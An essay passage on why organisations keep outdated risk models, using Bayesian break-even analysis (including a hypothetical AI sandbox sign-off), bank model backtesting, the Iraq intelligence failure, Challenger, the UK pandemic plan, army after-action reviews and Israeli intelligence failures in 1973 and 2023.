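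The near miss makes the sign-off much harder to defend, because it is now justified only if the initial chance of a false assumption was below about 0.07%, or one in 1,460. Approvers who want to continue have to claim that they were that sure about the sandbox before the connection happened, which they can't do if they wrote down 1%.

We can also use the break-even value to work out how strong the evidence needs to be. If the initial chance that the assumption is false is 1%, a near miss pushes the risk over the limit when it is more than about twice as likely under a false assumption as under a true one. People can disagree about the 30% and 1% figures as long as they agree that a leaky sandbox makes a stray connection at least two or three times as likely.

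Ord and colleagues used the same approach on the collider. They set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths against a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people. They then assumed, optimistically in their view, that only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw. Even then, the risk stayed within the limit only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument was below 0.15%. They said they had no idea what that chance was, but anyone who called the risk acceptable now had to defend the claim that it was below 0.15%.

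A reviewer can judge whether a break-even value is plausible by comparing it with how often careful people make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the leading journals get. They also report that hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, and that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly in rounding and copying. None of these is a rate for AI sign-offs, and many of the errors were trivial, but they make a claim of one in 1,460 look bold.

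A false assumption does not always mean that the risk was higher than people thought. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety report. The report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the report's conclusion still held.

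The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics but misapplied it to this bomb. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest checking the theory, the model and the arithmetic separately, since experts who are right to trust the theory may still have left something out of the model.

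Break-even analysis still relies on an estimate of the chance that a failure causes harm, here 2%, which is often the hardest figure to estimate. If an escape had a 10% chance of causing serious harm instead, the break-even chance of a false assumption would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and the original sign-off would fail. A reviewer who cannot settle the harm figure should calculate the break-even value for several plausible ones. If they all lead to the same verdict, the reviewer doesn't need to settle the figure. Otherwise, the harm figure needs further investigation.

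It is also safest to take the initial estimate from the file. Someone who knows about the near miss will tend to remember the sandbox as more doubtful than it seemed at the time. Applying Bayes' rule to that inflated estimate would count the near miss twice.

### A numerical trigger that banks use

Bank regulators have used a numerical trigger for reviewing banks' risk models since the 1990s. A bank that relies on its own model must calculate its daily value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, the bank then counts the days on which it lost more than that over the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model would average 2.5 of these exceptions.

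| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier for the capital requirement | Chance for an accurate risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | about 0.03% |

The false-alarm rate follows from the binomial distribution if each day has an independent 1% chance of an exception. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions in a year are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. About 10.8% of accurate risk models will therefore have five or more exceptions in a given year by chance.

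The test also misses many bad models. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a model that covers only 98% of days, with twice as many exceptions as it should have, still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. At 97% coverage, the chance is 12.8%. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but would also fail more models that are accurate, so the Committee chose graded zones over a single pass mark.

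The way bank regulators treat the amber zone is worth copying in other industries. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank in that zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid a higher capital requirement. The current rules require the bank to explain every exception. They also count a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce the figures, so it gains nothing by not checking.

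Counting exceptions has limits even in banking. A loss slightly over the threshold counts the same as an enormous one, although the Basel Committee told supervisors to worry more about the enormous one. A sudden market change can also cause several exceptions, which breaks the assumption that each day is independent.

Serious harms are rare, which is the bigger problem for other fields. Banks get a new result every trading day, but the AI developer in the example would see no serious harm in 78% of years even if its sandbox leaked all along. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 0.05% a month, it would need about 500 years of testing without serious harm.

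Near misses are far more useful. If the developer agreed in advance to review the sign-off after any unexplained connection, it would detect a leaky sandbox within a year about 99% of the time. The false-alarm rate would be about 11% a year, close to that of the Basel test. Those figures depend on staff noticing and reporting the connections, so an organisation that punishes people for reporting them will lose its best evidence.

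### US guidance on bank models

US regulators also publish general guidance on the statistical models that banks use to make loans, price assets and measure risk. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced the best-known version, SR 11-7 of April 2011, with a letter known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own copy of the 2011 guidance on 17 April in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

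The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It recommends comparing that output with real outcomes and monitoring whether changes in products, clients or markets have made a model less reliable. It also advises banks to consider the risk from assumptions that several models share. The same advice would have applied to the commanders, who all expected the same bomb.

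The guidance is a much weaker trigger for reopening past decisions than the Basel test. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they called novel and rapidly evolving.

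The OCC addressed part of that gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners that takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists measures that banks might consider in response, including procedures for suspending an AI system and records good enough to reconstruct its important actions.

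*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, highlights the framework's warning that validating an AI system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or supplier changes can alter its behaviour. But *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the framework's language is mostly permissive. A bank that takes the warning seriously will have to decide for itself which changes should send an approved system back for review.

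## Why do organisations keep using an outdated risk model?

An organisation can have all the evidence it needs to reopen a decision and still not do so, sometimes because people misread the evidence or because nobody has the job of reading it. Five mechanisms explain much of this, though some are better supported than others.

### Assumptions lose their sources

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial stocks of biological or chemical weapons. A presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 on what had gone wrong. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, begins with the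 discoveries that followed the Gulf War of 1991.

Before that war, the agencies had made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They then learned that it had hidden a far larger programme and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They were right to correct their risk model, but Iraq's work on enriching uranium essentially ended in 1991, so the new model was out of date almost as soon as they adopted it.

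For some years the analysts acknowledged what they didn't know. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, and said they had no firm evidence that it had started. By 2002 most agencies had concluded that Iraq had started. The commission blames "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first.

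The estimate of 500 tons came mostly from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from its capacity to make chemical weapons. Analysts also claimed that Iraq had produced much of the stock in the past year, because satellite images showed activity at ammunition depots. That claim held only if the activity involved chemical weapons, and a later reassessment found that it did not. The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts who did not know this may have mistaken the increase in images for an increase in activity.

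Uncertainty grows quickly when judgements depend on one another. Suppose there are three judgements, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the one it rests on is right. The chance that all three are right is then only 51%, but a policymaker who reads only the last judgement will see the 80% figure.

A bad source can also affect judgements about subjects it never mentioned. Some chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had few such weapons left. Then an informant known as Curveball, who turned out to be lying, described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Someone who later checked the sources on chemical weapons would not have come across Curveball.

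The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a report after its source had been discredited. Material from another informant went into the October estimate even though officials already knew he was a fabricator, and it reached Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council almost a year after they had discredited him. The same thing could happen with the stairwell doors in the office building. If the supplier withdrew their certificate, somebody would need a list of every fire plan that relied on it.

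The belief from 1991 also changed how analysts read new evidence. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The government's rocket specialists said that the specifications were too exacting for rockets. This was a key assumption, but they had not done the easy check of looking up the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of comparable American ones.

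British analysts had a similar experience. Lord Butler's statement introducing the 2004 British inquiry, *The Review of Intelligence*, said that official estimates of Iraq's capabilities had fallen steadily until 1994 or 1995. Suspicion grew again after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq admitted to programmes it had concealed. According to extracts from Butler's report published by the Los Angeles Times (2004), officials took great care that no single statement in the government's public dossier on Iraq went further than the intelligence assessments, but they left out the warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of those assessments. A summary can therefore make readers too confident even when every line is accurate. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes the later Chilcot inquiry, which found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified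 certainty.

The analysts' defenders point out that Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and obstructed them for years, and that other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake. The commission largely accepted this. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to abandon the weapons, so the agencies could hardly have been certain. But the commission criticised the agencies for treating a reasonable hypothesis as a presumption and then demanding proof that it was false. Nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed source could have led them to the opposite conclusion, a standard that evidence would almost never meet.

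### Damage comes to look normal

Unlike the analysts of Iraq, who had too little data, engineers can have years of measurements and still gradually depart from a sound risk model. The best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed.

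In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision back through earlier flights. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers at NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, investigated and concluded that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint. They accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. As more flights came back with damaged rings, they judged the new damage partly against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules and documented their reasoning.

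Small concessions can add up to a large one. If engineers accept damage up to 30% worse than the worst they have accepted before, four such increases can bring them to almost three times the original damage. A reviewer who compares each flight only with the one before it will never see a large change. The reviewer has to compare each flight with the original specification, or with a new one justified by a fresh test.

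Some of those involved gave a simpler explanation, which is that managers overruled their own engineers. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers, who had clearly not come to see the danger as normal, recommended waiting for warmer weather because they feared that cold would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then reversed it. Allan McDonald, a senior Thiokol engineer who opposed the launch, gave this account in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). The presidential commission on the accident also concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

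Vaughan explains the years before that night more convincingly. By that night, NASA had flown with damaged rings so often that the engineers had to prove the next flight was unsafe, which they could not do with the data they had. McDonald better explains why their warning failed even though they gave it clearly. An organisation that only taught its engineers to notice drift could still fail to act on a clear warning.

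A study of a disaster, such as Vaughan's, can show how normalisation happens but not how often it is a mistake. Engineers on complicated machines accept many small departures from the design, most of which probably never hurt anyone, and Vaughan chose a case in which one did.

### Luck looks like safety

The engineers could at least point to calculations. People may also become more comfortable with a danger simply because they have survived it.

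In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. This resembles the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, except that the lucky manager's story contained a plain warning.

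Another of their experiments put participants in charge of a rover on Mars and asked them whether to keep driving when a dangerous storm threatened. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. They felt safer, although the experimenters had given them no reason to think the rover had become sturdier.

Surviving a risk is usually only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a driver thinks each storm has either a 1% or a 10% chance of wrecking the rover, and considers the two equally likely. The rover would survive three storms 97% of the time at the lower risk and 73% at the higher one. Surviving three storms should therefore raise the driver's confidence in the lower risk from 50% to only about 57%.

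A near miss that reveals a fault should raise the estimate of risk, as the stray connection did in the sandbox example. A manager who records such an event as "no damage done" will lower the estimate instead.

The way people describe a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that people became more complacent after near misses that looked like disasters avoided, and more cautious after those that looked like disasters that almost happened. A report that a falling tree "missed the house" may therefore prompt less caution than a report that it landed where the children usually play. The choices studied were mostly hypothetical. A real operator with a mission to lose might be more careful, though deadlines could make them less so.

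### People defend what they chose

People who approved a risk model find it harder to accept evidence against it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to allocate research money between a company's divisions. Some first chose which division to fund and then learned how it had performed. Others read that someone else had made the choice. In the next round, the students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most money.

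Later attempts to reproduce this result were mixed. *Escalation Bias* (1993), by J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, did not find the effect in marketing decisions. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people responsible for the original decision were more likely to persist with it. Responsibility seems to matter on average, although it doesn't make everyone persist.

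Persisting can also be sensible. A project may need money to recover from a bad year, and Staw's students couldn't know whether theirs would recover. The experiment shows bias because two groups in the same position acted differently, but it can't show which group chose the better amount.

Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), a study of California banks. After senior executives left, their banks tended to set aside more for bad loans and write more of them off. We would expect this if the departing executives had been reluctant to admit their mistakes. However, new executives also benefit from declaring losses early, since they can blame their predecessors and start from a lower base.

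One remedy is to give the review to someone who did not approve the original decision. A newcomer has less to defend, but may not know which assumptions matter. The Robb–Silberman commission wanted analysts to stay on one subject long enough to become experts, yet acknowledged in *Case Study* that long service can make them rely too heavily on past judgements. It may be best to appoint an independent reviewer who can question the original approver and has a file that sets out the key assumptions.

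### Nobody owns the update

Britain's pandemic plan went out of date mainly because nobody was required to look at the evidence, whereas in the cases so far somebody had at least looked.

The UK Government's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011) was the country's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. It planned for a disease that would make half the population ill and, without effective treatment, kill 2.5% of those people. In a population of 67 million, this meant about 837,500 deaths. The strategy also assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences.

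*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials believed that a plan for flu would adapt to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". For rare and dangerous infections, the health service had a separate programme that routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them, but nobody had prepared to do this for a whole country.

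The assumption about containment did more damage than the estimate of deaths. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the old plan, cites a worst case of 840,000 deaths from an unmitigated respiratory pandemic, almost the same as before. The biggest change was in the view of what a government could do about such a pandemic.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | The government publishes the strategy |
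| 2016 | Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic, produces 22 lessons |
| November 2018 | Officials record that the strategy needs a "refresh" |
| January 2019 | The Cabinet Office's emergency planners pause most other work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal |
| November 2019 | Officials again record the need for a refresh, this time within six months |
| Early 2020 | Covid-19 spreads, and the government virtually abandons the strategy |
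| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus are still incomplete |
| March 2026 | A new strategy replaces the one from 2011 |

Hallett found that there was no formal system for reviewing the strategy and that no minister directly oversaw whether anyone reviewed it. Jeremy Hunt, one of three health secretaries who held office while it was in force, did not recall anyone advising him that it needed an update. Officials in Wales appear to have thought they should do nothing until the UK-wide board had revised the strategy. The board in Scotland did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Many people had some responsibility for the strategy, but each could reasonably believe that someone else had to take the next step.

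Officials mostly blamed a shortage of staff, especially during the preparations for a no-deal exit. That explains some of the delay, but the work that followed Cygnus was already about two years late, and Hallett concluded that it would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Since 2009 the Cabinet Office had also moved resources to deal with at least 32 other emergencies. Such interruptions are so common that a schedule for updating a risk model has to allow for them.

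Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that the no-deal work had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy, and it understood its supply chains better. These were real benefits, but more staff would not have corrected the assumption that containment was impossible.

Outside approval made the problem harder to see. The UK ranked highly in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for disease outbreaks. Hallett observed that the country was at best prepared to carry out its flawed 2011 strategy. An audit of the warehouse could have falsely reassured its owner in the same way.

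Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested printing an expiry date on such documents. Hallett agreed, and recommended a substantive reassessment at least every three years. A plan with an expiry date would lapse, rather than continue indefinitely, if nobody acted. The expiry date could still fail to prompt a reassessment if officials simply printed a new one. The "refresh" they had in mind in 2018 and 2019 was a minor update that would probably have left the main assumptions unchanged.

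In its reply, the UK Government (2025) accepted some of this and said it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and now updated its national risk assessment several times a year. It refused to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk, because that department knows the subject best, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in the most serious risks. It also rejected a single UK-wide emergency strategy as unwieldy and unsuited to devolution, and argued that it could update separate plans for each risk more often.

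Ministers did not commit to an independent statutory body, the reform that Hallett considered most important (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In April, McFadden (2025), the Cabinet Office minister responsible, wrote to Hallett that a separate review would address how to bring more independent scrutiny into the system. The government's reforms make it clearer who should update a plan, but they do less to help when that person fails to update it and nobody outside has the power to object.

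The new strategy covers five routes a disease might spread by, so planners no longer have to assume a repeat of the last pandemic. It draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal. The UK Government says the full findings are due in winter 2026, although Hallett had asked for a report within three months of the end of any exercise.

### When it is reasonable to keep the old model

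Keeping an old risk model is sometimes right. Reviews take skilled people away from other work, staff have to learn each new plan, and most alarms are false. Israel, for example, mobilised at great expense in the spring of 1973 for a war that did not come until October. The Robb–Silberman commission accepted that analysts can't start every assessment from scratch or ignore history.

Suppose an organisation gets 50 alarms a year and only one is genuine. Fully reviewing each one costs £20,000, and catching the genuine alarm would prevent a loss of £500,000. Reviewing every alarm would cost £1 million to save half that amount, so the managers would be right to refuse.

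They would still be wrong to do nothing. Suppose a quick check costs £1,000, catches 90% of genuine alarms and dismisses 90% of false ones. The checks would cost £50,000 a year, and the six or so full reviews that followed would cost about £116,000. For a total of about £166,000, the organisation would prevent £450,000 of losses on average. So a manager who says that a full review would be too expensive has answered only part of the objection.

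The claim that only one alarm in 50 is genuine may come from the outdated risk model. If it does, every alarm the managers dismiss will seem to confirm it. They can test the figure by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen dismissed alarms each year.

When an organisation has kept its model for good reasons, there is evidence that someone considered changing it. Before the alarm, someone wrote down what would change their mind, and it was something they could plausibly observe. The American analysts of Iraq's nuclear programme would fail this test, because almost nothing they were likely to see could have changed their minds. When an organisation dismisses an alarm, the file should give a reason that would not have applied equally well to a genuine alarm. "Nothing bad happened" is not such a reason for most near misses, because usually nothing bad happens even when the danger is real.

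Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision to postpone a review. In January 2019, moving staff from pandemic planning to Brexit, which was weeks away, may well have been sensible. A minister could have recorded that choice, stated the risk of leaving the 2011 strategy in force, and set a date for returning to it. But the strategy was already more than seven years old, and Brexit cannot explain why nobody had reviewed it before the referendum.

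## What have military reviews found, and did they prevent a repeat?

Armies review their work at every scale, from a squad's short talk after an exercise to a national commission after a war. Experiments provide quite good evidence that the small reviews work. The large ones are harder to judge because each follows a different disaster, and nobody can see what would have happened without the review.

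### The after-action review

Before the 1970s, umpires told US Army units how they had done in mock battles. An umpire might decide the outcome of an assault from the attackers' numbers, speed and noise (Morrison and Meliza, 1999, *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*). Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on their mistakes. The soldiers often resented the lecture and doubted the verdict.

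In 1973 the Army's researchers introduced a cheap way to determine who had shot whom in training. Every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle, and he scored a hit by reading an opponent's number, firing a blank and reporting the number. In early trials, soldiers began meeting of their own accord to work out what had happened. The researchers made these discussions a formal part of training in the mid-1970s, modeling them on the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall had held with soldiers straight after combat in the Second World War. According to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), line officers took about a decade to accept the method fully, and the Gulf War was the turning point.

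The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the review discussion into four parts. The participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what went right or wrong, and work out how to do the task differently next time. A facilitator asks open questions and lets the soldiers reach their own conclusions. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours. Leaders plan the review before the exercise starts, and afterwards a specific person has to make each change.

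The current manual, training circular TC 7-0.1, keeps the same steps of planning, preparing, conducting and following up. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) lists retraining, revised procedures and shared lessons among the follow-up actions.

In a fictional example from Morrison and Meliza, a tank platoon fails to provide covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. In the discussion, the company learns that the first platoon reached its position late. It then chooses a better way to coordinate movement with covering fire. If an umpire had lectured the company instead, it might have learned only that the first platoon had failed.

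### What the experiments measured

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), combined 46 samples from 31 studies of teams and individuals in military, medical and other settings. Those who held debriefs outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three studies with unusually large effects. The average debrief took only about 18 minutes.

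The reported percentages all match a change in rank. The 25% improvement therefore means that a typical team that debriefed would move from the middle of the comparison group to about the 75th percentile, not that it would score 25% more points.

Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis (2021) is larger and covers several measures of successful training. It includes 61 studies, according to an Australian Catholic University evidence summary for teachers of health students. Muñoz (2022) gives its average effect as 0.79 standard deviations, which would put the typical participant at about the 79th percentile.

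Both results are encouraging, but the conditions studied differ greatly from those of a ministry reviewing its defence plans. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's collection, 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. The six from real settings had a slightly smaller average effect, 0.56. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random. The effect was 1.07 for subjective ratings of performance but 0.58 for objective measures, so enthusiasm may account for part of the benefit. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without, but only two samples had no facilitator.

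The researchers measured only performance, using data such as simulator reports, game scores and hospital records. These data can show that people got better at a task, but not whether anyone noticed that the task rested on a false assumption.

### A review can leave the plan's assumptions alone

Argyris (1977), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compared most organisational learning to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees corrects the temperature whenever it drifts, without anyone questioning the setting. He called this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also ask whether 68 is the right temperature.

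Suppose the enemy in the tank example had a new missile that outranged the covering platoon's guns. The company could hold an excellent after-action review, perfect its timing, and still lose the second platoon again. The soldiers would have compared the battle with the plan without asking whether the plan could still work against that enemy.

Captain James Long argues in a Modern War Institute article that this weakness is built into the method. He says "What should have happened?" is the wrong question when nobody yet knows what should happen. He adds that senior officers dominate many discussions, and that units store the lessons in shared folders and forget them when people move on.

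Long describes what he has seen and offers no measurements. He also overstates how closed the method is, since the 2013 guide encourages soldiers to find more effective ways of meeting the commander's intent. But soldiers still judge their performance against that intent and the Army's written standards. If the commander has misunderstood the enemy, a platoon sergeant with 45 minutes is unlikely to correct the mistake. Someone with more authority has to review the commander's assumptions, and armies have usually done so only after a catastrophe.

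### Israel, 1973: waiting for the wrong war

Israeli military intelligence had a risk model for Egypt, later known as "the Concept". The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, summarised it in 1974 as two assumptions. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple its airfields, and Syria would not attack without Egypt.

The Concept was based on good information. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, was spying for Israel and had passed on records of what Egypt was asking the Soviet Union for. Egyptian leaders did think they needed better aircraft, because an army trying to retake all of Sinai would have to cross open desert under Israeli air attack.

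President Anwar Sadat then chose a smaller war. In October 1972 he told his generals to prepare to fight with the weapons they had, and he replaced the war minister, who had objected. The army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank a few miles deep, and leave the rest to diplomacy. Anti-aircraft missiles could protect this narrow strip from the Israeli air force, and infantry with portable guided missiles could stop Israeli tanks. Egypt no longer needed the aircraft that Israeli analysts were still watching for. Watching for them was a sensible way to anticipate a full invasion of Sinai, but it could not reveal preparations for a smaller attack.

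The other key assumption was that Israel would have time to call up its reservists, who made up most of the army. The defence plans counted on about 48 hours' notice, and Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had assured commanders that he could give them enough warning. The definite warning came about ten hours before the attack.

| Date in 1973 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
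| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces are in position to attack | Analysts say that Syria will not go to war without Egypt |
| 1 and 3 October | A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, argues that an Egyptian exercise may be cover for an attack | His superior does not pass the papers on |
| 4 and 5 October | Soviet advisers' families leave Egypt and Syria | Analysts are puzzled but still call war unlikely |
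| 5 October | Aerial photographs show an unprecedented build-up along the canal | The regular army goes on high alert, but the government does not call up the reserves |
| Early on 6 October | Marwan warns that war will begin that day | Mobilisation begins, and Egypt and Syria attack at about 2 p.m. |

Each sign had an innocent explanation, because Egypt had held exercises before. But analysts who dismiss signs one at a time can miss their combined weight. Suppose analysts started with a 2% chance of an attack, and each of the five signs was three times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. If the signs were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 83%. They were not fully independent, since one large exercise could produce several of them. Even if the five counted as only two independent signs, the chance would be about 16%, which is very high for a war that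 the army needed 48 hours to prepare for.

Zeira had also been right in the spring, when the army mobilised and he said that war was unlikely. This made him more credible in October, although a correct forecast in May did not show whether the Concept still held.

### What the Agranat Commission changed

Less than a month after the fighting stopped, the government decided to hold an inquiry. Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, chaired the commission, which published its first report in April 1974. The commission found that the central part of the Concept had become obsolete in practice, and that analysts had clung to it and explained away the evidence against it.

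The commission recommended removing Zeira, several other intelligence officers and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It cleared Meir and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility. Elazar protested that he and Dayan had relied on the same intelligence. The commission reasoned that a chief of staff should have formed his own view, whereas a minister could rely on his professional advisers. Dayan had been chief of staff himself, which made that distinction harder to accept. After public protests, Meir resigned within days.

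The commission also wanted more than one body to assess intelligence for the government, so the Mossad acquired a research arm and the Foreign Ministry strengthened its own. Military intelligence set up a review department, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Talmudic Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers argue against the prevailing estimate and can send their papers directly to senior decision makers. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, described the department in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007).

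These reforms targeted analysts who were too sure there would be no war, and for a while Israeli officers were too suspicious instead. In November 1977, when Sadat offered to come to Jerusalem, the chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that the visit might be a deception, but it led to a peace treaty. The US agencies that underestimated Iraq before 1991 later overcorrected in much the same way.

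### 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 attack, Israel was again relying on a belief about what its enemy wanted. On October 7, 2023, gunmen led by Hamas broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The Israeli army published its own inquiries in February 2025. It had thought that Hamas was deterred, was more interested in governing Gaza than in a major war, and would give some warning if that changed. Its planners assumed that Hamas could cross the border at up to eight points, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. The commanders at Khobar Towers had similarly underestimated the size of a bomb.

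Israel had Egypt's plans for crossing the canal before the 1973 war, some of them from Marwan, and it again had its enemy's plan before the Hamas attack in 2023. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained the plan, which they code-named Jericho Wall, more than a year before the attack but judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. In the hours before the attack, Hamas fighters switched their phones to Israeli networks. Officers noticed and discussed it overnight but did not put the border forces on full alert.

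In November 2025 a panel of retired officers led by Major General Sami Turgeman judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate and concluded that the army had held enough good intelligence to raise the alarm. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then dismissed several former commanders from reserve duty and reprimanded some serving ones. He also called for a wider outside investigation, since an army can't examine the government that gives it orders.

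Ministers have resisted the kind of inquiry that followed the 1973 war. Under a 1968 law, the government can establish a state commission of inquiry, but the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu first said that an inquiry should wait until the war was over. His government later argued that much of the public would not trust a panel chosen by the court. In November 2025 the cabinet decided to set up its own commission, with ministers deciding its mandate, and in December the Knesset gave preliminary approval to a bill to let politicians choose the members. Opponents, including many bereaved families, objected that ministers would be choosing the people who would judge them.

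### Why the earlier reform did not suffice

Israel already had plenty of dissent in 2023. The review department still existed, and the analyst who recognised the exercise said so plainly. Richard Betts foresaw part of this problem in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought that an official devil's advocate could become a ritual. A unit whose job is to disagree with every estimate will disagree just as often when the estimate is right, so a busy general can't judge the estimate from the objection alone. He has to read the argument and decide whether it is good.

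Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), he argues that Zeira held back some special listening devices in 1973 while his superiors believed they were in use. Zeira, in his book on the war, blamed Marwan and called him a double agent. If Bar-Joseph is right, a new department could have done little about a director who kept information from his colleagues. This explanation works less well for 2023, when people in several organisations shared the same belief for several years.

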